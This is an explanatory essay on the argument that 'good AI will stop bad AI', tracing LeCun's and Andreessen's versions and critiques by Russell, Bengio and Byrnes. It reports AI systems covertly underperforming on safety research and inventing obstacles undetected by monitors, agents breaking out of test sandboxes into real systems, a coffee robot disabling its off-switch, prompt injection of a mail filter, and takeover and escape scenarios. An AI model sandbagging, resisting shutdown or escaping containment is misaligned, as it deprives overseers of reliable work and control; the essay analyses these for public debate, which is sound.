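# The argument that good AI will stop bad AI, in industry and public debate since ChatGPT

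## What the argument says and what it needs to be true

People who argue that good AI will stop bad AI expect both attackers and defenders to have AI. They think defenders will have more or better AI, because the people who want to protect things outnumber and outspend the people who want to break them, and that defenders will therefore contain the harm. Many also conclude that governments then have less reason to restrict who can get the most capable systems.

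In this debate, "good AI" means AI that defenders use to protect people and systems. "Bad AI" means AI that attackers use, or AI that causes harm against its makers' wishes. The same model can be either, since it can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank's engineers or for a thief. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives this dual use as the reason it is uncertain which side gains more.

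Specialists had argued over such claims for years, but a wider public took them up only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, partly because anyone who could type could now give instructions to a capable system, and partly because superhuman AI seemed closer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that ChatGPT and the newer model GPT-4 had led him to cut his estimate of the time left before superhuman AI from 20 to 100 years down to 5 to 20. In the spring of 2023, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and anyone who opposed the pause had to explain what else would keep people safe. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, answered that a pause would hold back only the well-meaning. BizPac Review (2023) quoted him as saying, "You definitely want the good guys to have strong AI." Yann LeCun,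 then chief AI scientist at Meta, summarized the argument to TIME in early 2024 as "my good AI against your bad AI".

BizPac Review, a conservative American site, compared Gates's answer to the "good guy with a gun", the gun-rights slogan that only an armed good man stops an armed bad one, without meaning it as criticism. Critics use the same comparison to attack the argument. David Wroe (2026), in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, used it against an op-ed by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the full text, which Open Forum republished as *Balance of terror*, Wroe asks readers to imagine all 8.3 billion people on Earth holding very big guns, in the hope that the good ones shoot better. Wroe also grants that AI is more than a weapon, and the comparison fits some versions of the argument better than others. A gun protects its owner by threatening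 or shooting somebody, but AI can also protect people by fixing the flaw that an attacker was relying on, so that no fight is needed.

### Three threats under one name

"Bad AI" can mean AI used by a malicious person or a hostile state, or a system that nobody is directing. Speakers switch between these meanings, sometimes within a sentence.

The most common meaning of "bad AI" is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts cyberattackers into nation-states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. All but the nation-states are private individuals or groups. Many of these have modest skills, and the prospect of prison deters some.

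A hostile state also misuses AI, but it belongs in a separate category. It has large teams, secret methods and its own networks for disguising where an attack comes from. It can pay for its own models, and no police force can arrest it. The distinction between states and criminals is not always clear. Lohn points out that some criminals work under a government's protection and that some government hackers moonlight for criminal gangs.

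A rogue AI is a system that pursues harmful actions nobody asked it for. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio attributes the danger to systems that act in the world without a human to check whether their actions are acceptable. Some restraints that work on people would not work on these systems. For example, Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that armies have mostly avoided biological weapons because a released pathogen may infect the side that released it, but an AI system trying to eliminate humanity would not be deterred by that risk.

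Because of these differences, evidence about one threat may not apply to another. A mail filter that catches more fraud than last year's is evidence about misuse by criminals, but it is weak evidence about what a foreign intelligence service could do. It has little bearing on whether anyone could overpower an AI system acting on its own.

### Three things "stop" can mean

The verb "stop" is also vague. Stopping an attack can mean preventing it, detecting and blocking it under way, or repairing the damage afterwards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) places these along a causal chain in which somebody uses an AI system in a harmful way, the use leads to an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider effects. Society can intervene before each stage, and the paper calls these interventions avoidance (before the harmful use), defense (before the initial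 harm) and remedy (before the wider effects).

Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear phishing messages, deceptive emails tailored to one recipient, to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer. The company can prevent some attempts by making its employees' names and addresses hard to find, and a credible threat of punishment will deter others. To defend against messages that are still sent, it can train employees to spot them, run software that flags suspicious mail, and require a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in and sells the files to a foreign government, the company can limit the damage if it has already planted false documents among the real ones.

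Bengio and colleagues divide the same topic more finely, into resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting. Their examples for cyberattacks, most of which don't need AI, are a second proof of identity at login, networks split into segments to contain an infection, backups that the attacker can't reach, and rules that make organizations report incidents so that others can learn from them.

A promise that AI will stop an attack may mean that the attack will not happen, or only that the victims will recover. The difference may be small when money is stolen, since a bank can refund it. Deaths from an engineered epidemic are irreversible, so there the promise has to mean prevention or very early detection.

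### One phishing email

Suppose a criminal wants an accountant's password and asks a commercial chatbot to write an email in the style of the accountant's boss. The chatbot may refuse, meaning that the model, or a filter its provider has added, classifies the request as dangerous and blocks it.

The criminal then turns to an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. Public debate often calls such models "open source", though that term strictly requires more, such as the training data and code. The criminal runs the model on their own computer, where no provider can see it being used, and Bernardi and colleagues note that a small team with access to the weights can remove the safeguards cheaply. Whether the developer was wrong to publish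 the weights depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds beyond what the criminal could already do with older models, a search engine or ordinary skill at imitation.

The email now reaches the firm's mail filter, which also runs on AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) explains that developers train such systems on large records of normal activity and known attacks, including phishing emails. The system learns what normal activity looks like, flags whatever departs from it, and takes steps to contain the threat. The filter is a downstream defense, meaning that it operates where the attack arrives rather than inside the AI model the attacker used. It therefore operates whether or not another company's chatbot refused the attacker's request.

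Suppose the filter misses this one and the accountant opens the attachment. The attachment exploits a vulnerability, a flaw in the firm's software that an attacker can use. An update that removes the flaw is called a patch. A flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. AI can help attackers or defenders find such flaws. If defenders get a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, before most attackers do, they have a head start on finding flaws and writing patches. But a patch protects only the machines where someone installs it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

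The filter itself has to be aligned, which means that it reliably does what its developers or users intend. It can be misaligned without any malice. For example, if the developer rewards it for reducing complaints about lost mail, it may learn to let nearly everything through, which would score well but leave the firm unprotected.

The argument also depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. If a criminal spends another $100 on phishing and a firm can undo the effect with $10 of extra filtering, the balance favors defense. If undoing it takes $1,000, the balance favors offense. The balance can change as both sides spend more. Murphy and Stone, drawing on older work, explain why this can happen with software flaws. When both sides search only a little, the attacker will probably find a flaw the defender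 has missed. But a program contains a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough might find them all.

Lohn finds that other writers use the term for the amount of damage, the leverage a small country gains by threatening a large one, and even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. His review of the literature on cyber conflict collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose the target and the time, while defenders build the network where the fight takes place and can watch everything that moves on it. Lohn concludes that AI will help with some of these things and hurt with others, and that cyber conflict as a whole is too varied for a single answer.

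### Six conditions

Bengio sets out to rebut a version of the argument in which everyone has a very capable AI system and the good systems win because there are more good people. Having more good people does not by itself make the good systems win. Bengio names some of the missing conditions, and Byrnes (2022) adds more in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI stands for AI with general, human-level abilities). The argument needs six things to be true.

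1. The defending AI does what its owners intend. An owner's goodwill does not guarantee this, and an attacker may also be able to subvert the system from outside, for instance by hiding instructions to the mail filter in the text of an email.

2. Defenders' models are about as capable as attackers' models. Defenders must also be free to use them, and the think tank CEPA warned in 2026 that premature regulation could limit or delay their access to the best ones.

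3. Greater resources turn into successful defense in the domain at issue. They may do so for email and not for poisons: *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) raises the possibility that even a very capable protein model will not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

4. The defense arrives in time. For a software flaw that means a patch on the machine before the attack, and for a new pathogen it means a countermeasure before the disease has spread widely.

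5. Someone is able and willing to do the defending. That person or organization needs money, staff, a reason to bother, and enough trust in the defending AI to let it act.

6. No single system pulls far ahead of the rest, and the defending systems do not fail or change sides together. A sudden lead could come from one algorithmic discovery, the case that worried Bengio most in 2023, or from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better; a joint failure could come from thousands of defenders relying on copies of one model with one flaw.

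How much each condition matters depends on the threat. Stopping email fraud depends heavily on whether ordinary firms install filters and keep them current, and one vendor's faulty product does limited damage. Alignment matters far more against a rogue AI, because developers would probably build the defending systems with much the same methods that produced the rogue one.

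## Yann LeCun: "my good AI against your bad AI"

LeCun gave the argument its best-known wording, "my good AI against your bad AI," in an interview on January 26, 2024, which TIME published the following month. He used the phrase twice, once about people who misuse AI and once about AI that behaves badly. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. Unlike them, he thinks the idea that AI could wipe out humanity is preposterous.

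Billy Perrigo, the interviewer, asked LeCun why he was sure that Meta's policy of publishing its models' weights would not arm people who wanted to do harm, especially if attacking turned out to be easier than defending. LeCun answered that the systems of the time were too weak to matter. He cited a RAND Corporation study which, by his account, found that they did not help someone planning a biological weapon, because they only repeated what a search engine would find. For future systems, he said, society could either keep the technology secret and hope that bad people never got it, or open it as widely as possible so that progress would be fast and the bad people would "always trail behind", and he favored opening it.

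LeCun did not explain here why defenders would stay ahead of attackers. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same model on the same day, so any lead must come from something else, such as the greater numbers or computing power that open-source advocates cite.

The phrase came up again when Perrigo asked about a person who craves power and builds that craving into an AI. LeCun replied that "smarter, good AIs" would take down any badly behaved AI, whether somebody made it bad on purpose or designed it poorly, the way police and armies deal with people who behave badly. This version of the argument covers rogue AI as well as misuse, but it also requires the good AIs to be smarter than the bad one and somebody to be able to deploy them against it.

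### The police comparison

Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy a gun anywhere, but the police still have a legal monopoly on force. When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. He then turned to how AI is built, saying that there are millions of ways to do it badly and that what matters is whether there is a way to do it well.

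LeCun is right that a police force can survive in a country full of handguns, partly because the state keeps the heaviest weapons for itself and partly because an officer in trouble can call on more officers, then on courts and prisons. LeCun's policy has no equivalent to the state's control of heavy weapons. When Perrigo asked whether Meta should keep publishing its models as they approached human-level intelligence, LeCun first answered yes.

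Police can also fail often without disaster, since a city still functions when most burglaries go unsolved. But *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on whether well-behaved AI could stop an AI capable of seizing power, argues that if an attacker can win in a single domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, strong defenses in every other domain do not help. The essay's example is an AI that escapes its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon once, and threatens to fire again. The essay calls this argument a theorem, but it is nearly true by definition, and it remains unclear how capable an AI would have to be to win this way. The police comparison therefore works well for online fraud, where society absorbs many losses, but much less well for takeover or engineered disease.

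### From a joke in 2016 to the debates of 2023

The idea was at least eight years old by then. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a Facebook post that LeCun had labeled as not really serious. LeCun wrote that engineers already know how to make machines that beat people at one narrow task, such as a $30 toy that plays chess. So if anyone built a malevolent general AI, others could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. With equal computing power, he argued, the narrow AI would win because it could devote everything to that task, while its opponent would have to spend part of its resources on taking over the world.

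Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, took LeCun's remark as a joke and did not answer it. But LeCun made the same claim in earnest in 2019. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published an opinion piece in *Scientific American* arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, disputed it with them on Facebook. LeCun replied that designers would not be stupid enough to leave out safeguards, that they could add new ones when trouble appeared, and that even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable. He also said that a narrow AI built for defense would beat an evil superintelligence with similar computing resources every time, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

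Chess is a poor guide to this contest. A chess program can be narrow because the board and the rules are fixed. An AI that is trying to escape control could copy itself to other machines, hire people, or lie about what it is doing. A program that had to find and disable it would need to understand computers, money and human behavior about as well as its target does, so it could not be narrow. LeCun's later wording, "smarter, good AIs", no longer depends on narrowness. But it is also less reassuring, because few people worry about the motives of a narrow system like a chess program.

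Russell called the idea of protective robots terrifying and said the National Rifle Association would probably approve. Bengio, who was moderating, said he took Russell to mean that the defending machines would carry weapons and could be misaligned too, so they might leave the world worse off. Nearly every later criticism of LeCun's argument starts from this point.

LeCun replied that if people can build AI clever enough to foil their attempts to give it good goals, they can build equally powerful AI to set the goals. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces fakes, such as invented photographs, and the other learns to tell them from real examples. Bengio, whose group had introduced that technique, replied that the judging network tends to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the other network trains hard against it, the other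 network settles on a narrow output that passes the judge but is not what anybody wanted. Bengio thought research could probably deal with such problems, but did not think it had done so yet.

LeCun took the argument to a larger audience in June 2023, when he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at the Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. He argued that good people with powerful AI would stop bad people with powerful AI, and that humanity would solve the safety problem in the normal course of building the technology.

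Earlier that year LeCun had argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. LeCun compared AI systems to corporations, which he considers superhuman entities that societies already control through law. Yudkowsky doubted that corporations are superhuman in the relevant sense, and said he was not sure that all of Meta's employees together surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. Others pointed out that the East India Company had raised armies and conquered territory before laws restrained it.

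LeCun also wrote in that exchange that the worst possible outcome was that nobody would find a good way to make such systems safe, and so nobody would deploy them. This is hard to reconcile with "my good AI against your bad AI". If responsible developers hold back because they cannot make their systems safe, the only powerful systems in operation will belong to people who did not hold back, leaving no good AI to counter them.

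### Who sets the goals

LeCun expects trustworthy AI defenders to exist because people decide what machines want. He told TIME that AI systems "will be subservient to us" however smart they become. Humans evolved a drive for dominance, he argued, because they live in groups with hierarchies. Orangutans are intelligent but lack this drive because they are mostly solitary and have no use for it. He said an AI would have the drive only if somebody built it in, which would be stupid, and nobody would buy the product. Perrigo replied that humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species.

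Russell objected in 2019 that a machine can act against people without any such drive. He described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human nearby may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the human would switch it off one time in a hundred, a robot that leaves the human alone delivers the coffee 99% of the time, while a robot that presses the button delivers it every time. The best plan for getting coffee therefore includes pressing the button, and this holds for any chance of being switched off, however small. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal.

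Zador answered that attacking a human is risky in the real world, because people fight back. That does change the calculation, because if attacking would make the robot fail to get the coffee more than one time in a hundred, it does better to leave the human alone. But by this argument the robot behaves well only while it is weak enough for an attack to be risky, and the debate is about more powerful machines.

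LeCun thought that a few extra terms in the robot's objective would fix the problem, and compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. He also thought that goals a machine adopts as means to other goals are much weaker than the ones its designers build in. Russell doubted the easy fix. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he argues that when a system's objective mentions only some of the features of the world it can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values if that improves the ones mentioned. For example, a delivery robot whose objective covers speed but not pedestrians will drive too fast, and nobody can list everything else the objective should cover.

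LeCun and Russell disagreed about Facebook for the same reason. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks once it saw the side effects, which he took as evidence that people correct bad objectives. Russell took it as evidence that competent engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, since the objective was wrong and the company did change it. Their underlying disagreement is about whether there will be time to correct the objective of a far more capable system that has reasons to resist the change.

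Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, examined whether LeCun's own design for human-level AI justifies his confidence. The design includes an Intrinsic Cost module, which designers fix in advance and the AI cannot change. This module computes a single number that stands for discomfort, and the AI plans its actions to keep that number low over the long run. A second part, the critic, learns from experience to predict the number. The designers therefore set the goals, as LeCun says, by writing the Intrinsic Cost module. LeCun suggests giving the AI equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social drives that would make it find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant.

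Byrnes objects that hunger, pain and curiosity give the AI reasons to seek control. If the AI finds a low battery unpleasant and people might decline to recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. The social drives are supposed to outweigh this, but nobody knows how to write them as code.

Byrnes considers the most obvious approach. People watch video from the robot's cameras and score each scene on whether the humans nearby are happy, whether they are praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a neural network to predict those scores, freeze it, and install it in the module. If the robot then strapped people into beds and kept them on a heroin drip, and they thanked it deliriously for keeping the drip on, the network would probably give the scene ten out of ten for happiness and praise and zero for pain, the best possible result.

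Byrnes does not predict that particular outcome, but he argues that the scoring network has learned from ordinary scenes, while a capable planner searches through extraordinary ones, including scenes that only new technology would make possible. Wherever the network scores a scene too high, the planner finds a plan that looks wonderful. The critic can make the same kind of mistake when it judges plans unlike anything it has encountered. Bengio had described a similar weakness in 2019, in which a system optimizes against a flawed judge and finds the flaw.

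One reader replied that in LeCun's design the module would probably receive the AI's internal picture of the world rather than raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the scoring errors less severe, but saw no reason they would disappear. People would also have to score an internal picture they could not read.

Byrnes concludes that developers might find, and perhaps publish, a recipe for powerful AI that does not care about people before anyone finds one for powerful AI that would fight on humanity's side. There would then be no good AI to deploy, however many good people there were and however much computing power they owned. Byrnes concedes that a solution probably exists, since human brains sometimes produce kind people. His criticism applies most directly to the kind of AI LeCun wants to build, and less to the language models that companies now sell. It shows that LeCun assumed,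 in a few sentences, a solution to a research problem that Byrnes himself had spent years on without solving.

### A good AI that cannot act freely

Byrnes had already argued in 2022 that even if somebody solved that problem, good AI would still fail to stop out-of-control AI in many situations. He said that attack might be easier than defense, and that good AI could also be held back by limited resources, by owners who do not trust their own AI, and by responsible people's reluctance to use AI aggressively.

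The point about resources reverses LeCun's 2016 joke, in which only the evil AI had to divide its efforts. A company with a powerful AI will want it to write software and serve customers, and will use only part of its capacity to guard against a threat that may never appear. Anyone defending a whole society must also protect hospitals, power stations and water supplies at once, while an escaped AI can put most of its effort into whichever is weakest.

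Distrust is harder to fix, because it is often reasonable. An owner who cannot tell whether an AI is reliably aligned will want to limit its access, approve its actions and be able to shut it down. Each precaution slows the AI down, and an AI that has escaped its owner works under none of them. Even a well-aligned AI has this handicap unless its owner knows it is well aligned. In an emergency, the owner has to be sure enough to hand over, say, control of a national telephone network within the hour.

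Responsible owners are also unlikely to order drastic action. The most reliable way to stop a dangerous AI may be to prevent anyone from building it, which could mean interfering with a laboratory that has so far harmed nobody. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* mentions LeCun and argues that the law may not allow his good AI to stop the bad one. An AI that obeys its owners also has to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does, whereas an escaped AI can break into servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people.

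How much the defender may do depends on who runs it. A private security company could guard its clients' systems but would have few powers outside them. An AI police force could act only inside its own country and only after somebody had broken a law, so it could do nothing about an AI that gained power entirely by persuasion. An army could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war, and a secret service would run a similar risk if anyone discovered its operations. The defender can also go ahead if the owner of a dangerous AI wants it stopped, but if the owner believes it is harmless, or wants it to take over, perhaps only the police could step in.

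The law also helps defenders, as the essay acknowledges. They can raise money openly, employ staff, speak to the public and get help from the authorities. These advantages are large against ordinary criminals and are much of the reason police usually beat gangs. Nobody has been able to measure whether they would be large enough against a very capable AI.

Byrnes thought that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society were unlikely to close the gap. The options he considered more promising were all extreme. One was to prevent by force the creation of any AI with general, human-level abilities. Another was to build friendly AI that its owners could not correct or switch off, which would free it from their hesitation but leave no remedy if it was less friendly than they thought. The last was to build an enormous defensive system after an AI catastrophe had convinced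 people they needed one. He thought all three were unlikely to happen. His pessimism goes further than his evidence, since he was reasoning about systems that did not exist, but the handicaps he lists are easy to recognize in organizations that need legal approval before they act.

### What LeCun said in 2026, and what the year's evidence shows

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs. In several talks and interviews in 2026, he defended the same optimism, mostly on other grounds. He came closest to the old slogan at the VivaTech fair in Paris. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he dismissed fears about security there by saying that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those too. Spam filters are an example of good AI working against bad messages, but some phishing emails still get through, so "fixed" may overstate their success.

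In Seoul in October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports him as saying that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further) so that they do not give dangerous answers, and that with proper standards building AI is safer than building jets. He also said that current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, an exception he had not made in 2024. The exception for software is awkward for his argument because AI is already used there for both attack and defense.

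LeCun himself has limited trust in today's AI systems. Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that almost none of the current AI agents, systems that take actions by themselves, can predict the results of what they do, and that this "might be dangerous". In the Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for AI that is controllable and safe by design, and said that language models get their safety only from fine-tuning. An agent that cannot predict the results of its actions would be bad at policing other AI, so by LeCun's own standards, researchers have yet to build the AI that is supposed to do this.

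During 2026, several companies' AI agents broke out of tests and into real computer systems. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about this. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments that were supposed to contain the agents, and added that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Anthropic was more critical of its own models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it disclosed that Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests, and judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

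Both explanations can be true, since a tighter sandbox would have prevented the break-ins whatever the models were inclined to do. But a sandbox doesn't help someone who wants to use AI for defense, because the AI has to work on real networks with permission to change things. Its owner depends on its judgment about which systems it may touch. If many labs are as weak on security as LeCun believes, that also counts against his argument, because people who need good AI will buy it from those labs.

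OpenAI has published evidence that designers do not fully control what their systems do. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), the company reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research and did not say so. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then compared matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more powerful. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

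This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that an AI has only the goals its makers give it, since nobody at OpenAI set out to build a model that would quietly do less on safety work. It also bears directly on his argument, because he suggested in 2019 that AI could do safety research, which is the work of making AI trustworthy. And it supports the distrust that Byrnes described, because an owner who learns that monitors can miss a drop of more than a third in completed work has a good reason to tightly restrict a defending AI.

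The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. It is not evidence that the model wishes to dominate anyone, and OpenAI said that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been the right response. The company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so not every capable model has this fault. LeCun could fairly say that this is normal engineering, in which a company finds a defect, publishes it and works on a fix.

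Everyday experience also supports his view. Most deployed AI systems do serve their users, by translating letters, fixing code or catching spam. LeCun said in 2024 that a product that regularly worked against its customers would soon have none. That commercial pressure works best on failures that customers can see, and even OpenAI's own monitors mostly did not see the failure there. This matters little for a mail filter, since the firm using it will notice when fraud gets through and can switch vendors. An AI with the powers of a police force or an army might get its first real test in the emergency it was built for, when its owners could no longer replace it.

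## Marc Andreessen: use AI as a defensive tool against criminals and hostile states

Marc Andreessen's version of the argument is about people who misuse AI. He accepts that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI to do harm, and he wants governments and companies to use it to protect everyone else. LeCun also expected good AI to take down badly behaved machines, but Andreessen thinks a machine cannot turn bad by itself.

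Andreessen helped create Mosaic, an early web browser, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, pointed out that AI is central to many of the startups Andreessen invests in. In June 2023, a16z published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which addresses five common fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with hate speech and misinformation, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen rejects the first four and agrees with the fifth.

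### From "math and code" to a defense program

Andreessen argues that banning AI before anyone can misuse it, as some people propose, could not work. Plutonium is hard to get, but AI is "math and code", which anyone can learn from free courses and open-source programs. To enforce a ban, he writes, a world government would have to monitor every computer, and the oppression would leave no society to protect. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) quoted the start of this passage and called the essay "self-recommending".

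He proposes enforcing existing laws instead. Hacking into the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and he knows of no proposed misuse of AI that is legal. If somebody finds one, he says, legislators can ban it.

Andreessen then raises the objection that the authorities should prevent crimes as well as punish them, and that preventing crimes committed with AI might seem to require banning it. He replies that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in the hands of criminals also make it powerful for the people whose job is to stop them. He therefore calls for "major efforts" to use AI in cyberdefense, biological defense and hunting terrorists, and he sees "no question" that a world full of AI will be much safer than today's.

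The legal step works best against people whom the police can reach. In a16z's *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, a podcast from March 2026, the firm's own experts said the police often cannot reach attackers. Anne Neuberger, a former White House deputy national security adviser, said that some countries shelter ransomware gangs and others shelter the cryptocurrency businesses that ignore money-laundering rules. Attackers can now set up and dismantle their servers faster, so evidence disappears sooner. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer and a former cybercrime prosecutor, said that getting legal help from another country takes months and sometimes years. Hostile governments are even harder to reach, and convicting whoever released an engineered virus would not bring back the dead, so protection against the worst crimes depends almost entirely on the defensive program.

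The only defense Andreessen describes in any detail is cryptographic signatures, which he suggests as a counter to fake videos. A newspaper or camera maker uses a secret key to create a code and attaches it to a file. Only the holder of the key could have produced the code, and anyone's software can check it and detect later changes to the file. Signatures would keep working however convincing the fakes became. But they don't use AI, so they don't illustrate his claim that the same capabilities serve both sides. They also authenticate only signed material, so until most phones, publishers and websites adopted the system, a bystander's genuine video would look as suspect as a fake.

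The essay doesn't explain how AI would defend against biological threats. In a second manifesto that October, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), Andreessen listed pandemics among the causes of death that AI could fix. AI may well speed up vaccine design, but people still have to manufacture the vaccines and administer them. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, which began as a Twitter thread, adds that even if the defense of infrastructure keeps up with new weapons, human bodies remain "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". Its author worries less about terrorists than about a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions.

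### Plutonium and chips

Andreessen's comparison with plutonium leaves out hardware. Training a frontier model takes many specialized chips, which are physical and scarce. A few weeks after the essay, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he joked that a newly created hostile AI could not take over the world because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had sold out of them.

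When the interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked about restricting China's access to chips, Andreessen agreed that hardware is easier to limit than software. If such limits could keep China five years behind, he said, "fair enough". But he expected the limits to fail eventually, as American efforts to keep other countries from getting the atomic bomb had failed. He also pointed out that Russia was still selling its oil despite an embargo.

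But a barrier that holds for five years would give defenders valuable time to patch software and stockpile vaccines. The essay offers a choice between free development and a world police state, and leaves out the policies in between, such as tracking who can train the largest models. According to the record on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked Canada's parliament for a similar policy, a framework for knowing who can train "a genius in a data centre". Bourgon feared that releasing such systems openly forever would make the world unstable.

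Andreessen's point is much stronger for models that already exist. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) reports that the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba passed 700 million downloads in January 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes renewed grumbling that governments should perhaps ban open weights now that AI is very good at hacking. A ban could delay the next release, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

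Espionage complicates his argument about hostile states. Andreessen told Stratechery he assumes that China has penetrated every AI lab and gets "nightly updates of everything". If he is right, American defenders cannot count on having better models than China, and would have to gain any advantage by using them more widely or more skillfully. The essay calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk and proposes to win the race, but its plan does not mention securing the labs, which would seem the obvious first step in a defensive program.

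### An AI without goals

Andreessen rules out rogue AI under the first risk, before he gets to the fifth. He writes that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals," and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. LeCun made the milder claim that AI will have no drive to dominate unless somebody builds one in. Andreessen's stronger claim removes rogue AI from the list of threats. It also implies that the defenders' own AI will do as it is told, since an AI without goals cannot have the wrong ones.

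If the claim is false, both of his remedies become weaker. Criminal law has nobody to deter if no person ordered the AI to do harm. Using AI across networks, laboratories and counterterrorism would also give a misaligned system access that it would otherwise have to steal. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* argues that rogue AIs would gain little power by spreading across the internet, and that people should worry more about AI deployed inside influential institutions.

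Several replies attacked this step. A contributor to *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save the World*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that an AI's lack of intentions would not rule out existential risk. Russell's coffee robot, which disables a human without malice, illustrates the point. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a fellow venture investor shared Andreessen's excitement about AI tutors and medicine but not his dismissal of the safety risks. *Why AI may not save the World*, a reply on LessWrong, also favored developing AI but warned that alignment research lagged far behind the models' capabilities.

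Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, went through the essay point by point in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023). He agreed with much of it, including that people overstate the danger of misinformation, that careless regulation can do more harm than good, and that it would be bad for China to take the lead. He objected that Andreessen had dismissed the possibility that people will fail to control models as the models reach and surpass human level. This objection also applies to the defensive program, because defenders need to control their models.

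In the Stratechery interview, Andreessen responded to criticisms of this kind. Thompson raised the thought experiment of an AI told to make paperclips that turns the whole world into them. Andreessen called it contradictory, because the AI would have to be clever enough to evade every control and stupid enough to care only about paperclips. He added that existing language models are already good at moral reasoning. Thompson asked whether Andreessen was also separating intelligence from motives, by expecting a machine smarter than people to have no will at all. Andreessen did not really answer this. His evidence about moral reasoning is also weak, since someone can reason well about ethics and still act badly.

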